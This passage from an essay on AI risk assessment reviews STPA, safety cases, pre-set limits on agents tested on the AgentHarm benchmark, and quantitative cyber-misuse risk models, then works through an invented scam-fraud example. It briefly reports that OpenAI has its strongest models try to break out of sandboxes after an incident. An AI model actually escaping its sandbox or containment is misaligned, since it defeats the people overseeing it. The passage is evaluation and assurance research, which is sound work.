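Analysts can turn such causes into requirements. The memory bug gives a requirement that an engineer can test, such as "After each reset, the software shall confirm that the memory is empty" (invented wording). Inverting the hazard gives only another "never" requirement, "The agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities". Mylius also suggests that STPA could help testers decide which evaluations to build by identifying the limits on a model's abilities that the rest of the system depends on. Where that works, the verification matrix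 can cover the harm indirectly.

The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is thin. Mylius judged the results himself by comparing them with an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same situation, which was not meant to be complete. No second team repeated the analysis, and nobody spent the same time on an ordinary workshop for comparison. He chose the four unsafe actions for variety, not importance, and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. His best evidence of value comes from a pilot at Google that concerned the reliability of its services, not harm from AI. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

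He recommends that an AI company run its own pilot, with one or two people and one threat model. They would compare their list with the hazards the company already knows about and record the hours they spent. This would be a fair test and take little effort.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

STPA produces a list of causes and safeguards, but someone still has to argue that the safeguards are enough. A safety case is a document that sets out this argument, with claims, reasons and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. Safety cases are attractive when a harm has no pass/fail threshold because they can combine trials, inspections and expert reasoning, and critics can challenge whichever is weakest.

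AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that these researchers borrowed the term and the basic idea but depart significantly from established practice. In their own field, safety assurance, engineers begin a safety case at the start of a project and update it until the product is scrapped. Feakins and her colleagues argue that AI safety cases mostly come after training, when a developer tests the finished model, finds no dangerous ability, and presents that as the reason to release it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with tests such as firing birds at the engine being one step among many.

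Their second complaint is about derived safety requirements. A car maker can start from a standard, rate a hazard and arrive at requirements for the steering. AI has no equivalent standard to derive from, and Feakins and colleagues rank setting such requirements among the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. This is the gap in the AI chain where a requirement on the system should be.

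They also warn that the original justification no longer holds if the method changes too much. AI researchers recommend safety cases because the method has worked in dangerous industries, but that record is not evidence for an AI version that drops the techniques those industries use.

The criticism that AI researchers ignore training fits some of its targets better than others. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers, "specifically focus on deployment decisions", though they add that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. The other founding paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this paper briefly discusses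 the whole life of a system. They also object to a proposal from Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", because it would split up stages that affect one another. That worry is reasonable, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with the criticism, because it deals with training.

The main question is whether a developer can give reasons from its design decisions. An engineer can point to the part that keeps a turbine blade attached, but a developer can seldom point to the training decision that gave a model an ability, or show that a different decision would have prevented it. Feakins and colleagues suggest decisions that might count, such as removing material on weapons from the training data. A developer would probably have to test the finished model to find out how much reassurance those decisions give.

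The paper's worked example doesn't supply the missing derived requirements. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which is another requirement that something never happen, and its evidence is other people's published research. The paper does explain that when safety engineers can't remove a risk, a named owner accepts what remains once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction was worth. It acknowledges that this is difficult to apply to AI, because if the worst outcome is the end of humanity, its severity is effectively infinite and no expense looks disproportionate. The principle works well for a scam, because somebody can weigh a £50,000 loss against the cost of a safeguard.

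OpenAI has since moved towards making safety arguments earlier in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those in aviation, because new abilities bring new complexity. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders get access.

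This partly answers the complaint about timing. The November post also contains something close to a derived requirement. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI decided that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes (isolated test environments) alone, and it now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. An inspector could check whether a model was trained that way. The company also has its strongest models try to break out, which is a demonstration, so a failed attempt proves less than a successful one. But OpenAI arrived at the rule about internet access after an incident, which is how engineers have often learned what to require.

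### Setting limits before an agent runs

Some researchers are trying to write derived requirements for AI agents in advance. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, use a method in which engineers list a system's goals, the obstacles to each goal, and a response to each obstacle. They add a score that the agent's software calculates from its logs:

score = min(1, P × S ÷ T)

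P grows with the number of times the agent has prompted the user. S rises when the user is slow to reply, refuses or gives up. T is the user's remaining trust. In one example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medicine, and the resident takes 15 seconds to reply instead of the expected five. The score is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five. At 0.6 the agent must stop or switch to a safer mode, and at a higher limit it must hand over to a person. Engineers set the scoring, limits and responses before deployment, so a reviewer can trace each response back to a goal.

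The evidence is preliminary. In 100 simulated runs, the score prevented every silent failure, while a system that relied only on a sensor failed in 96% of them. That failure rate is unsurprising because the simulation froze the sensor. Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the score to recorded runs of seven models on AgentHarm, a public set of 208 harmful tasks that includes fraud. It helped only two of the models, both of which already refused more than 80% of the tasks. For one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, blocked tasks rose from 175 to 189, and the share of fraud tasks blocked rose from 75% to 86%.

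In that test they replaced the user's delay with a severity figure for each kind of harm, 6.0 for fraud, so the formula already included the fact that the task was fraudulent, which a real agent would have to work out. With their default settings and nothing else counted, a fraud task reaches 0.6 only at about its fifth step, so a single request for a scam letter would get through. They conclude that the score amplifies a model's safety training but can't replace it. Limits of this kind seem useful for obstacles an engineer can name, but they do nothing about abilities nobody expected.

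### Estimating the whole route

Quantitative risk modelling goes furthest beyond testing. Analysts estimate a number for each stage of a scenario and multiply the numbers to get an expected loss. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that the usual thresholds measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces that risk. Many of them work at SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' frameworks.

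Researchers built nine models of cyberattacks, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They based the chance of success on the steps of the attack, which they took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first used case studies and reports on real attacks to estimate the risk without AI. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with given scores on two hacking benchmarks.

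Nine security experts estimated values for one of the nine models, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. Language models instructed to act as experts produced the estimates at scale, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible losses for each scenario.

For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. Testing only the chance of success would miss part of it, because the number of attackers and the number of attempts also rose in some scenarios.

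The uncertainty is large. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, which is where the answer matters most. The language models tracked the humans on probabilities but often gave lower figures for quantities. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI, but that is no reason to trust their estimates more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They defend publishing them because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, while labels such as "serious" and "moderate" do not.

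### What each fallback asks of a threat description

| Fallback | What the description must supply | What it can leave out | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBD or TBR entry | The name of the missing item, and an estimate if there is one | The final value | A task with an owner and a date |
| STPA | The losses, who could prevent them, and what each party can see | The attacker's skill; all probabilities | Unsafe actions, causes, and often new requirements |
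| Safety case | The hazards, the system's use and setting, and how much risk is acceptable | Numbers, if the reasoning holds without them | An argument that a critic can attack |
| Quantitative risk model | The number of attackers, their attempts, the steps and the damage, each with a range | Very little | An expected loss with a wide margin |

Only the TBD entry requires less detail than an ordinary test. The risk model requires more, but analysts can use guesses where a test needs facts, so it still works for harms that are hard to pin down. STPA requires a different kind of detail. The scam table has one line about the victim's bank, and an analyst using STPA would want several about who at the bank can stop a payment and what they know when they decide.

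### The part of the scam that needs a fallback

The matrix covers what happens once a novice has decided to run a scam. The objection that scams would become easy for "anyone" is also a claim about how many people will decide to run one. F-1 can't measure that number, because the team recruits the novices and tells them what to do.

A small risk model with invented figures shows how much this could matter. It assumes that each novice runs three scams a year, with ten victims each time, and that every victim who pays loses £5,000.

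| Case | Novices who try | Share of victims who pay | Losses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 13% | £19.5 million |
| The model fails F-1 | 1,000 | 24% | £36 million |
| The model passes F-1 but doubles the number of novices | 2,000 | 13% | £39 million |
| The model passes F-1 but attracts ten times as many | 10,000 | 13% | £195 million |

A model with no effect on any single novice could therefore do more damage than one that fails the trial. The team has a decent way to measure the share who pay and no way to measure the number of novices before release. The head of the fraud team therefore adds a row with a TBR:

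> F-2. If more than 1,500 (TBR) first-time scammers use the model in a year, then the developer shall require proof of identity for every new account.

Her note explains the figure, which is 50% more than without the model, and names her as the owner. Within three months she has to agree with two banks on how to identify first-time scammers in their case files and estimate what share of them used this model. If they can't agree on a method, the note commits the developer to asking for proof of identity anyway.

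STPA suits the part of the problem that involves the banks. The developer can use it to find out which of the banks' actions its conclusion depends on. It can't place requirements on a bank, so it would have to share the list and ask the banks to take those actions.

F-2 works only for a developer that sells access, because such a developer can tighten the conditions after counting the cases. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't do that, so it would have to decide before release, based on the estimate alone.
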